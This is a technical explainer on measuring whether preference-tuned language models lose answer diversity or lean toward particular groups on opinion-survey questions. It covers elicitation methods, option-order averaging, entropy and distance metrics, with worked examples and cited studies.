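# Telling lost diversity from group bias in the survey answers of preference-tuned language models

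## Spread and lean: the two changes to tell apart

Researchers study the opinions a language model expresses by giving it multiple-choice questions from public opinion surveys and comparing its answers with people's. The chat assistants in everyday use have gone through preference tuning, in which developers train a model toward the answers that human raters prefer. Such models can differ from people in two ways. They may give almost the same answer every time to a question that divides people, and their answers may be closer to some groups' views than to others'.

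One cross-national survey question shows how hard it is to tell the two changes apart. It asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put this question to a chat model that Anthropic had tuned on human feedback. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41.2% of respondents in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia chose it.

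The percentage alone doesn't show whether the model favours one group's side, has lost the variety of human answers, or both. Compared with Russia, where most people chose the economy, the model seems to disagree. Compared with the United States, it seems more to lack variety. A model that reproduced American opinion would name the economy about four times in ten, and one that simply dropped the American minority would behave much as this one does. So would a model whose raters cared a great deal about democracy. The percentage also doesn't show whether tuning changed the model, because that requires a comparison with the model before tuning. Durmus and colleagues report signs of both effects. Over the whole set of questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of the USA, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They also note that models tuned on human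 feedback tend to distribute probability less evenly over the options than models without such tuning.

### From a survey to an answer distribution

Each respondent in a survey picks one option, and the answer distribution is the share of answers that falls on each option. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, write it as a weighted sum over a set of respondents H:

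D(q) = Σ wₕ F(h, q), where the weights wₕ add up to 1

F(h, q) is person h's answer to question q, coded as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. With equal weights, the formula just counts answers. Survey organisations usually supply unequal weights to correct for a sample that doesn't match the population. Suppose a sample has eight older people, who all say yes, and two younger people, who both say no, while the population is half old and half young. The raw distribution is 80% yes and 20% no, but the weighted distribution is 50% each, so weighting alone can change how divided a population appears to be.

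To get a group's distribution one runs the same sum over the group's members only. Santurkar and colleagues did this for 60 demographic groups in the United States on 1,498 questions from the American Trends Panel of the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. Durmus and colleagues did it by country. Groups can differ enormously. On whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), show these two distributions from the cross-national data:

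| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Not a moral issue | Depends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Japan | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

A language model also has an answer distribution, which researchers obtain by reading the probabilities it assigns to the options or by asking it the same question many times.

### Base models, post-training and preference tuning

A base model is a language model that has so far been trained only to predict text, so it continues whatever text it receives. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was made from that base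 model, replies in two sentences with Bush's name and the dates of his terms. A base model and the model that developers made from it are a matched pair.

Post-training is everything that happens between the two. In Lambert's outline, it starts with instruction tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning follows, and developers now often add reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics. The difference between a model and its base therefore results from several kinds of training, and comparing the two is not enough to attribute that difference to preference tuning.

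The classic form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two or more answers to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers train a separate reward model to predict these judgments, then adjust the language model to make answers with high predicted scores more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model directly on the same kind of comparison, without a reward model. Both methods use judgments of whole answers, and the rejected answer affects training as well as the chosen one.

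Preference tuning could produce each of the two differences. Raters have opinions, which can influence the answers they prefer. A comparison records that one rater preferred one answer, but on its own it doesn't show how a population would divide between the two. How far the training then concentrates probability on the preferred answer depends on the training formula.

### Defining and measuring the two

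Spread is how widely an answer distribution covers the options. Lean is which answers, and so which group's side, it favours.

A common measure of spread is normalized entropy. For n options with shares p₁ to pₙ it is

−(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

where an option with share 0 contributes nothing. The numerator is the ordinary entropy and log n is the largest value it can take, so the result runs from 0, when all answers are the same, to 1, when all options are equally likely. The base of the logarithm cancels out.

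Normalized entropy is 1 for (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). For (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10), with natural logarithms, the four terms are 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230. They sum to 1.280, which divided by log 4 (1.386) gives 0.92. For (0.99, 0.01, 0, 0), the terms sum to 0.056 and the result is 0.04. As answers concentrate on fewer options, normalized entropy falls slowly at first and steeply near the end, so it is still within a tenth of its maximum in the second example, where the first option is four times as common as the last.

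Low spread is not a defect in itself. Answers on alcohol have a normalized entropy of 0.18 in Pakistan and 0.62 in Japan, so a model imitating Pakistani respondents should be nearly unanimous. Judging a model's spread requires comparing it with people or with its own base model. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared six tuned models with people, asking the models to answer as members of particular groups. Normalized entropy averaged 0.75 for the human answers and 0.32 for the models' probabilities over the options. When the same models instead stated in percentages how the group would answer, the average was 0.85, somewhat flatter than the human answers. The method of asking can therefore determine whether a model appears to have too little spread or too much.

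Entropy also ignores the order of the options. On a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0) and (0.50, 0, 0, 0.50) both score 0.50, although the first population differs only mildly and the second is split between the extremes. With the options numbered 1 to 4, the variance is 0.25 for the first and 2.25 for the second. Many researchers therefore prefer the variance or standard deviation for ordered scales. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, divides the model's standard deviation by the human one, so 1 means the same spread as humans and 0.5 means half as much.

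Lean can be measured in several ways. On an ordered scale, the average position of the answers is a natural measure. For unordered options, one can use the most likely option, or the share of answers that fall on the option one group prefers. In every case, the answers can favour a group only if the groups differ on the question.

Small examples show that either change can happen alone. The options are again numbered 1 to 4.

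| Change | Before | After | Average position | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean only | (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40) | 2.0 to 3.0 | 0.92 to 0.92 |
| Spread only | (0.10, 0.40, 0.40, 0.10) | (0, 0.50, 0.50, 0) | 2.5 to 2.5 | 0.86 to 0.50 |
| Concentration on the first option | (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.99, 0.01, 0, 0) | 2.0 to 1.01 | 0.92 to 0.04 |

In the first row, the distribution is reversed, so the model has changed sides and kept all its variety. In the second, the extreme answers have disappeared but the balance between the two sides is unchanged. The last row is harder to classify. It shows the pattern researchers have reported for some tuned models, including OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which usually put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Lean measured by the most likely option doesn't change in this row, because the first option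 leads both before and after, but lean measured by the average changes a lot. Both results are correct, so choosing between them means deciding whether a majority view that has replaced the minority view counts as a move toward the majority's side. A published result on "bias" may depend on that choice.

With only two options, lean and spread have even less room to change separately, because a single number, the share p of yes answers, describes the whole distribution. Changing p from 0.7 to 0.3 still reverses the lean and leaves the spread unchanged. But a stronger lean always reduces the spread: normalized entropy is 0.97 when p is 0.6, 0.72 at 0.8, 0.47 at 0.9 and 0.08 at 0.99. If the question on democracy and the economy is treated as having just these two answers, the Anthropic model's entropy is 0.10 and the American public's is 0.98. Any model with an equally strong preference would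 also have an entropy of 0.10, whatever the cause. Longer scales loosen this constraint but don't remove it. On a scale from 1 to 4, the variance can reach 2.25 when the average is 2.5, but no more than 0.29 when the average is 1.1.

### What depends on the answer

If the problem is mainly lean, the raters are an obvious possible cause. Santurkar and colleagues found that the answers of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and high-income Americans, while base models were closest to moderate and lower-income groups. This shift is consistent with the crowdworkers OpenAI described in its paper on InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, who were mostly young and had college degrees. As Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge, the match is only suggestive, because OpenAI has not published who rated answers for its production systems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human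 Feedback* (2024), an article that shares its main title with Lambert's book, discusses what developers could change, including how they select evaluators and combine their individual judgments.

Even a panel of raters that mirrors the population exactly may not restore spread. If 60% of the panel favours answer A, training that keeps pushing up the more popular answer can still produce a model that gives A every time. In that case the training objective needs to change, a view that Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) take in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same description of a respondent and the same question 50 times, and repeated this for 100 combinations of description and question. In 57% of the combinations, the answer never varied. They propose, among other changes, rewarding groups of sampled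 answers together, because a reward for single answers makes it optimal to repeat the best one. They have not tested this proposal.

The model may still be able to produce the missing answers. If so, an easier fix may be enough, such as sampling at a higher temperature (a setting that flattens the model's probabilities) or putting the options in a new order each time. Whether this works has to be tested, because the spread of the original answers does not show it.

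The distinction also bears on whether a model can stand in for survey respondents. A researcher who wants to simulate individuals who disagree needs spread, but a model whose own answers hardly vary might still give a good estimate of how a group divides. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three matched pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 questions about the economy. When the researchers pooled individual answers from each model, the base model came closer to the human distributions in every pair. For the Olmo 3 pair with 32 billion parameters, the error was 0.27 for the base model and 0.43 for the post-trained one, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. When the models stated the percentages directly, the post-trained model did better, with an error of 0.19 against 0.22 for the base model. A second pair showed the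 same reversal, and in the smallest pair the two models were about level. Even so, Jang and colleagues warn against replacing human survey data with simulated populations where policy is at stake.

All this assumes that a model should match some population, which is not always the aim. Santurkar and colleagues offer their survey questions as a probe and advise against optimising for the match. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) lists three aims: distributional pluralism, which is matching a population; steerable pluralism, the ability to take on a given perspective faithfully; and Overton pluralism, which is presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. A single reply can present that whole range, so a model could repeat it word for word to every user and leave out no reasonable view, even though its answers would have no spread.

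On some questions, an assistant also has good reason to always give the same answer. The World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, asks on a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. Ziaei had a version of Tülu 3, with extra training on survey data, answer as 1,544 respondents from 11 countries, and it chose "never justifiable" every time. Kenyan respondents averaged 3.44. The output is wrong as a simulation of Kenyan opinion, but an assistant that reproduced the Kenyan distribution would tell some users that wife-beating can be justified.

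## Getting an answer distribution out of a model

When Ziaei's model chose "never justifiable" for every simulated respondent, the uniformity could have come from the model, the way it was asked, or both. Researchers get an answer distribution out of a model in three ways: they read the probabilities of the option letters at the start of the reply, they sample many replies and count the answers, or they ask the model to state in percentages how a group would answer. All three return shares that add up to 1, but they measure different things and distort spread differently.

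### Reading the first token

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe the standard way to turn these probabilities into an answer distribution, a method they take from Santurkar and colleagues. The prompt consists of the question, the options labelled A, B, C and so on, and the word "Answer:". The researcher takes the probability of each option letter as the next token, ignores all other tokens, and rescales the letters' probabilities to add up to 1.

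The model's next-token probabilities show how likely it is to write each option letter directly after the prompt. This method takes little compute, because one pass through the model gives the whole distribution without sampling error. But companies often restrict access to these probabilities. OpenAI's interface gave Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so they had to estimate a probability for any option letter outside the top five.

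Rescaling also hides how much probability the letters had originally. If A has 0.03 and B has 0.01, and the other 0.96 falls on words such as "I" or "As", the procedure still returns 75% and 25%. Chat models behave like this. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that for most questions none of the top five tokens was an option letter, so they had to add the instruction "Please respond with a single letter". A model that writes out its reasoning before answering does not give its answer in the first token.

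Even when one answer letter is clearly the most probable, the model may give a different answer when it can reply freely. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2024), who report that first-token probabilities and text answers don't match in instruction-tuned models. A researcher who wants to describe what users see should therefore compare the letter probabilities with a sample of full replies.

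### Sampling and counting

Sampling works with any model that returns text. The researcher asks the same question many times, assigns each reply to an option, and counts the replies for each option. This measures the answers a user would get, including refusals and answers that follow reasoning. It is also the most expensive procedure. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked each multiple-choice question ten times in each of six option orders, for 60 replies per question and model.

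Small samples understate the spread of answers. An option with a true share of 5% has a 60% chance of never appearing in ten replies and a 21% chance of never appearing in 30. With k options and N replies, the entropy of the counts is lower than the true entropy by roughly (k − 1)/(2N) on average, in natural-log units. For four options and ten replies, the difference is 0.15, or about 0.11 on the normalized scale.

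The sampling temperature changes spread more directly. At temperature T, an option with probability pᵢ gets the probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + … + pₙ^(1/T))

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, higher values flatten them, and lower values sharpen them, until at 0 the model always gives its most likely answer. Merzlyakova and colleagues sampled at 0.7, a common setting. A model that would split its answers 90 to 10 at temperature 1 splits them 96 to 4 at 0.7, and its normalized entropy drops from 0.47 to 0.25. The temperature alone causes this drop, so it would be a mistake to read it as an effect of preference tuning. If the reply is a single letter, the distribution of answers sampled at temperature 1 approaches the first-token distribution as the number of replies grows.

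A variant that needs fewer model calls is to request many answers in one reply, such as a string of 30 letters. These answers are not independent samples, because the model generates each letter based on the earlier ones and can balance the string. A model that would answer A every time in separate conversations could still write a string with equal numbers of As and Bs.

### Asking for percentages

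To get a verbalized distribution, the researcher names a group and asks the model what share of that group would choose each option, usually in a fixed format such as "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". This takes one short reply per question, and the researcher doesn't have to count answers.

A verbalized distribution measures the model's estimate of a population, which can be accurate even when the model's own answers hardly vary. If the prompt names no group, it isn't clear which population the percentages describe. Liu and colleagues found that verbalized distributions can also be too flat.

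### Stating a distribution and producing one

The effect of the choice of method is clearest when the right distribution is known. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister and her co-authors asked models to simulate the flip of a biased coin and gave the probability of heads in the prompt. The first-token probabilities of "H" and "T" were far from the stated values, while the verbalized percentages and a string of 30 simulated flips came much closer. Since the prompt contained the answer, missing knowledge cannot explain the error in the first-token probabilities.

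The researchers then ran the comparison on opinions. They used 100 contentious questions from Pew's American surveys, 100 cross-national questions that countries answer differently, and a new dataset in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a set of 235. The models had to answer as a particular group, such as Democrats or women. In one condition the prompt only described the group, and in another it also contained the group's real answer distributions for the five most similar questions. The researchers measured error as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and the human ones and ranges from 0 to 1.

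| Model | Verbalized percentages | String of 30 answers | First-token probabilities | First-token probabilities after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

Giving every option the same share would have produced an error of 0.363. All three models with first-token results had larger errors than that. GPT-4's was the largest, although its verbalized percentages were among the best.

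Verbalized percentages were also more accurate than strings of answers for every model. The strings' error was larger by 9% for GPT-3.5, 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Opus. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* calls this the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Part of the gap is sampling error, because 30 draws cannot reproduce a distribution exactly. Even 30 answers drawn from the true human distribution give an error of 0.115. Sampling error may explain the whole gap for GPT-3.5, but the gap for Opus looks too large for that.

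Even the best column does not show high accuracy. GPT-4's verbalized percentages had an error of 0.204 on the American opinion questions and the books, compared with 0.250 for crowdworkers who guessed the same distributions. People are known to misjudge the opinions of the other party, and their guesses are not an adequate substitute for a survey.

The last column is the most useful for judging spread, because temperature scaling flattens or sharpens a distribution without changing how the options rank. It halved GPT-4's error, so much of the original error must have come from excessive concentration. Llama 3 70B improved only slightly, but that doesn't rule out excessive concentration as a cause of its error. A high enough temperature makes any distribution nearly uniform, which would have brought the error down to about 0.363. The error after scaling was 0.469, so the temperature used was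 clearly not the best one for this score.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran their own comparison of verbalized distributions and token probabilities in instruction-tuned models for *SIMBENCH*, a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers and choices. They report that verbalized distributions did substantially and consistently better, so they use verbalized distributions for tuned models and first-token probabilities for base models.

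This is a sensible choice for finding out how well each model can predict people at its best, but a poor one for finding out what tuning changed. When Hu and colleagues compare base models with their tuned versions, the models in each pair differ in procedure as well as in training. If verbalized distributions are generally flatter, the tuned model's loss of spread will look smaller than it would if token probabilities were used for both models. "Better" here means closer to human answers, and a procedure can achieve that by bypassing the way the model normally responds.

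The same difference appears when many simulated people answer instead of one. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a model short descriptions of individuals, or personas, and combined their answers into a distribution for a demographic group. In a pilot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, they compared counting the single option each persona chose with averaging the percentages each persona stated. The averaged percentages were consistently closer to the human distributions. With single choices, the answers often piled up on one option, and across the 964 survey questions many options received no answers. Increasing the number of personas from 30 to 50 or 100 brought little improvement.

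Counting answers can make the less likely option disappear. Suppose 30 personas each lean 60 to 40 toward the same option. If every persona names its more likely option, the count is 30 to 0, while the average of the percentages is 60 to 40. Lee and colleagues report a temperature of 0 for their simulations, and at that setting a persona always names its most likely option. The personas in the pilot also differed little because the researchers had generated them from a single attribute such as gender, which Lee and colleagues suspect made the effect stronger. So the missing answers come partly from the counting rule and don't show that the model gives those options no probability.

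### The letter A and the order of options

A first-token distribution reflects the layout of the question as well as its content. To measure this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, with the options in different orders. They define "A-bias" as the average probability of the letter A over all orders, minus 1/k for a question with k options. Each option is labeled A equally often, so the A-bias is 0 if only the content affects the model's answers. A model that always answers A on a four-option question has an A-bias of 0.75.

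All 43 models showed substantial A-bias, and tuned models had about as much of it as base models. It was strongest in models with at most a few billion parameters, some of which chose the same letter almost regardless of the question. With a model as small as GPT-2, reversing "male" and "female" in the question about sex could make the model appear to represent a mostly female population.

A is normally also the first option, so the researchers varied letters and positions separately. Both affected the models' answers, and the letter usually had the larger effect. The researchers suspected that models favour A because so many English sentences begin with it, so they replaced the label B with I, an even more common first word. Small models then favoured I. Labels with more similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, somewhat weakened the letter bias but strengthened the position bias, so changing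 the labels is not enough to remove both.

The usual remedy is order averaging, which survey researchers also use because people tend to favour early options. The researcher asks the question in many orders, translates the letters back into answers each time, and averages the distributions. Covering every order takes 24 prompts for four options, 120 for five, and 720 for six. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used all orders for questions with up to six options, at most 5,000 orders for questions with more options, and no more than 50 for OpenAI's models because of the price.

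Fewer orders can be enough. Rotating a list of k options (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) takes only k prompts and puts every option in every position once, which cancels any preference that depends on letter or position alone. But rotation mostly keeps the same options next to each other, so Merzlyakova and colleagues added reversed orders.

### What averaging does to entropy

Averaging over option orders removes the false preference for whichever option is labeled A, but it can also create spread that the model doesn't show in any single order. Suppose a model always answers A on a four-option question. Its entropy is 0 in each order. Over the four rotations, each option is labeled A once, so the averaged distribution is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and its normalized entropy is 1, the same as for a population split evenly among the four options.

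The entropy of the average splits exactly into two parts. Let pₒ be the answer distribution in order o, p̄ the average over m orders, and H the entropy. Then

H(p̄) = (1/m) Σ H(pₒ) + (1/m) Σ KL(pₒ ‖ p̄)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all answers x of pₒ(x) log(pₒ(x)/p̄(x)). The equation holds because the logarithm equals log pₒ(x) − log p̄(x). Averaged over the orders, the log pₒ(x) term gives minus the average entropy and the −log p̄(x) term gives H(p̄), so adding the average entropy leaves H(p̄).

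The first term on the right is the average entropy within an order, which is how much the answers vary when the layout stays fixed. The second is the mutual information between the option order and the answer, which is how much knowing the order helps predict the answer. It is 0 if the order makes no difference and can't be negative, so averaging the answers over orders never lowers the entropy below the first term. Dividing every term by log k puts them on the normalized scale. Four imaginary models, each answering a yes-or-no question in two option orders, show the possibilities.

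| Model | Share of "yes" when it is option A | Share of "yes" when it is option B | Entropy of the average | Average entropy within an order | Information from the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Evenly divided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always answers yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly order-dependent | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

The top two rows have the same average distribution and opposite behaviour. A paper that reports only the averaged entropy cannot tell them apart.

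Averaging over answer orders affects comparisons between a base model and its tuned version. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that after averaging, base models of every size had a normalized entropy of about 1, whereas the entropy of tuned models varied more from question to question. Before averaging, the smaller base models had much lower entropy, so most of their apparent diversity came from the changing order. Suppose such a base model always picks option A, whichever answer is listed there, and its tuned version always picks "yes". Averaged entropy falls from 1 to 0, which looks like a complete loss of diversity. But within any single order, entropy is 0 both before and after tuning, and tuning has instead made the answer depend on the content of the question.

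Averaging over the two answer orders doesn't recover an undistorted opinion either. If a model answers yes based on the content 60% of the time and picks the letter A regardless of content the other 40%, it answers yes 100% of the time when yes is option A and 60% when yes is option B. The average of 80% leans in the right direction, but less strongly than the 100% that the content alone would produce.

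The information term needs a correction when answers are sampled, because replies will differ between orders by chance. With ten replies in each of four orders, this noise adds roughly 0.08 to the normalized term on a four-option question, even if the order has no effect. Randomly reassigning the replies to orders and recalculating the term shows how much of it is noise.

### When the format changes the result

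Researchers can also change the form of the answer. Merzlyakova and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions, agreement scales and free text in three tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. One of their items describes a girl who finds her maths class too easy and a boy who is afraid of failing it, and asks who is bad at maths. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose "Undetermined" in the multiple-choice version and strongly disagreed that the boy is bad at maths on the agreement scale, but answered "The boy" in free text.

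On 158 survey questions about gender, changing the answer format reversed the ranking of the models. Mistral 7B was closest to the American public with multiple-choice and free-text answers but furthest away with agreement scales, and Gemma showed the opposite pattern. Agreement scales gave the closest match to people overall, though Merzlyakova and colleagues caution that this is partly due to how the answer distributions were calculated. Each model rated its agreement with a separate statement for each option, and the researchers rescaled the average ratings to add up to 1. Average ratings of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 become shares of 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, with a normalized entropy of 0.89. A model with these ratings might still choose the first option every time if it had to pick one.

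Letting a model answer in free text introduces refusals and evasive answers. Another model had to sort the replies into the original options, and for the survey questions it labeled replies that matched none of them "Refused". Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues leave refusals out when they use the Pew questions, while Durmus and colleagues include them in the distribution.

Whether refusals count as answers can determine the result. If 100 replies contain 50 refusals, 45 answers of yes and 5 of no, counting refusals as a third option gives a normalized entropy of 0.78. Leaving them out gives 0.47. Counting refusals could therefore make a tuned model that refuses more often than its base appear more diverse, even if its actual answers had become less varied.

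### A protocol for matched pairs

For a comparison of a base model with its post-trained version, the following steps keep differences in procedure from passing as effects of training.

1. Use the same procedure and the same wording for both models. First-token probabilities and sampling work for either, and Grief-Albert and colleagues obtained stated percentages from base models too. If the tuned model needs a chat format, run it in the plain format of the base model as well, to see how much the format contributes.
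2. Sample at temperature 1, with the same number of replies for both models, and report both settings. Ten replies are too few to establish that an option is missing.
3. Ask each question in several orders, at least one full rotation of the options, and use the same orders for both models.
4. Record refusals and unclassifiable replies as a separate share before calculating anything from the remaining answers. With first-token probabilities, record the total probability of the option letters before rescaling.
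5. Report verbalized percentages separately, as the model's estimate of a named group, and don't merge them with its own answers.
6. Report the average entropy within an order, the entropy after order averaging, and the difference between them, for each model. A fall in the entropy within an order means that the answers have become more uniform under a fixed layout. If only the averaged entropy falls, the tuned model's answers have become less dependent on the order of the options.

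## How a distance score mixes spread and lean

Researchers usually compare a model's answer distribution with that of each group of people by computing a distance, a number that is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They then treat the model as reflecting the opinions of the group at the smallest distance. But a change of lean and a loss of spread can both increase this number.

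### The formulas

Take a question with N options. Let pₖ be the share of a human group that chose option k, and qₖ the model's share.

For ordered options, the usual choice is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. It is the least probability times steps needed to turn one distribution into the other. If neighbouring options are one step apart, it equals the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares:

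W(p, q) = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, for k from 1 to N − 1

Pₖ is the share of the group that chose option k or an earlier one, and Qₖ is the corresponding share of the model's answers. If 70% of the group's answers but only 50% of the model's are at option 2 or below, 20% of the probability has to move between options 2 and 3 to make the distributions match. Adding up these amounts for every pair of neighboring options gives the distance.

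Santurkar and colleagues turn this distance into an opinion alignment score, which is the average over all questions of

1 − W(p, q) / (N − 1)

The divisor is the largest possible distance, which occurs when a group always picks the first option and a model always picks the last. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means they are at opposite extremes.

They chose an ordered distance because survey options usually form a scale. Suppose everyone answers "A great deal" on a four-option scale. One model always gives the next answer, "A fair amount", and another always answers "Not at all", at the far end. A measure that ignores order would rate the two models equally wrong. The Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second, so their scores are 0.67 and 0.

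An ordered distance needs a position for every option. Santurkar and colleagues number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, leave refusals out, and place a final option such as "Neither" at the average of the others. Merzlyakova and colleagues use the same positions but caution that the steps between categories may not be equally large in meaning. Some questions have no order at all, as Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025) point out in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) and Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, therefore keep the Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and use the total variation distance for the rest:

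TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

This is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the group, however far they would have to move.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, familiar from the analysis of option orders, is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

The value of KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. KL(group ‖ model) is large when the model gives little probability to answers that are common in the group. KL(model ‖ group) is large when the model often gives answers that are rare in the group. Hong and colleagues warn that swapping the distributions can change the conclusion about whether a model represents people.

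The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint, mₖ = (pₖ + qₖ)/2, so the order no longer matters:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1. Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance.

### One model and two opposed groups

Suppose group A answers (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) and group B answers (0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40). Both groups are imaginary, and the figures follow from the formulas above. Their answers are mirror images, so the groups differ only in lean.

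One model gives every option a share of 0.25. Its cumulative shares are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, while group A's are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. The gaps are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15, so the model's distance to A is 0.50. By symmetry, its distance to B is also 0.50. Another model always picks option 2, so its cumulative shares are 0, 1 and 1. Its gaps to A are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, and its gaps to B are 0.10, 0.70 and 0.40.

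| Measure | Uniform model, A | Uniform model, B | Always option 2, A | Always option 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Opinion alignment score | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.733 | 0.600 |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Jensen–Shannon (base 2) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| KL(model ‖ group), natural logs | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.20 | 1.61 |
| KL(group ‖ model), natural logs | 0.11 | 0.11 | infinite | infinite |

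If tuning turned the uniform model into the one that always picks option 2, both alignment scores would fall, and the model would now look closer to A than to B. A researcher who ranks the groups would report a bias toward A, while one who tracks the scores over time would report that the model has become less like both groups. Both reports would be correct, but it would be false to say that the model moved toward A, since its distance from A rose from 0.50 to 0.80.

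Group A and the model have the same average position, 2.0, so the distance of 0.80 between them comes entirely from missing variety. The distance of 1.20 from group B combines missing variety with lean, because the averages also differ, and the score doesn't show how much each contributes.

For a model that always gives one answer, the Wasserstein distance is the average number of steps between that answer and people's answers. This distance is smallest when the model's answer is the group's median. A model that always picked option 1, the most popular answer in group A, would score 0.667 with A, while one that always picked option 2 would score 0.733. Total variation ranks them the other way, with distances of 0.60 for option 1 and 0.70 for option 2, so the choice of measure affects which model looks more representative even though neither varies its answers.

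The Wasserstein distance also favours repeated answers in the middle of the scale. A model that always picks option 1 gets an average score of 0.50 over the two groups, and one that always picks option 2 gets 0.667, although neither has any spread.

This matters for results such as those in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, for which Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked three models how important God is in life, on a scale from 1 to 10. Their bias score is the Wasserstein distance between a model's answers and those of real respondents, divided by its maximum of 9. When the Polish model Bielik answered as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it put 90% of its probability on 5, whereas 37% of the real respondents chose 10. The bias was 0.365. A model that always answered 5 could not have a bias above 0.56, because no answer is more than five steps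 away, while a model that always answered 10 could have a bias of 1.

### When only one answer matters

Measures that ignore order behave even more simply for a model with all its probability on one option. Let s be the share of the group that chose this option. Then

- TV = 1 − s
- KL(model ‖ group) = −log s
- JS = 1 + ½ [s log₂ s − (1 + s) log₂(1 + s)]

The model puts 1 − s too much probability on its one option and 1 − s too little on the others combined. Total variation is half the sum of these two gaps, which is 1 − s. KL(model ‖ group) is 1 × log(1/s), because the options the model never picks contribute nothing.

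The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of KL(group ‖ m) and KL(model ‖ m), where m is the midpoint of the two distributions. At each option the model never picks, m is half the group's share pₖ, so that option adds pₖ log₂ 2 = pₖ to KL(group ‖ m). These terms add up to 1 − s, however the group divides its remaining answers. The repeated option adds s log₂(2s/(1 + s)) to KL(group ‖ m) and log₂(2/(1 + s)) to KL(model ‖ m). Averaging the two totals gives the formula.

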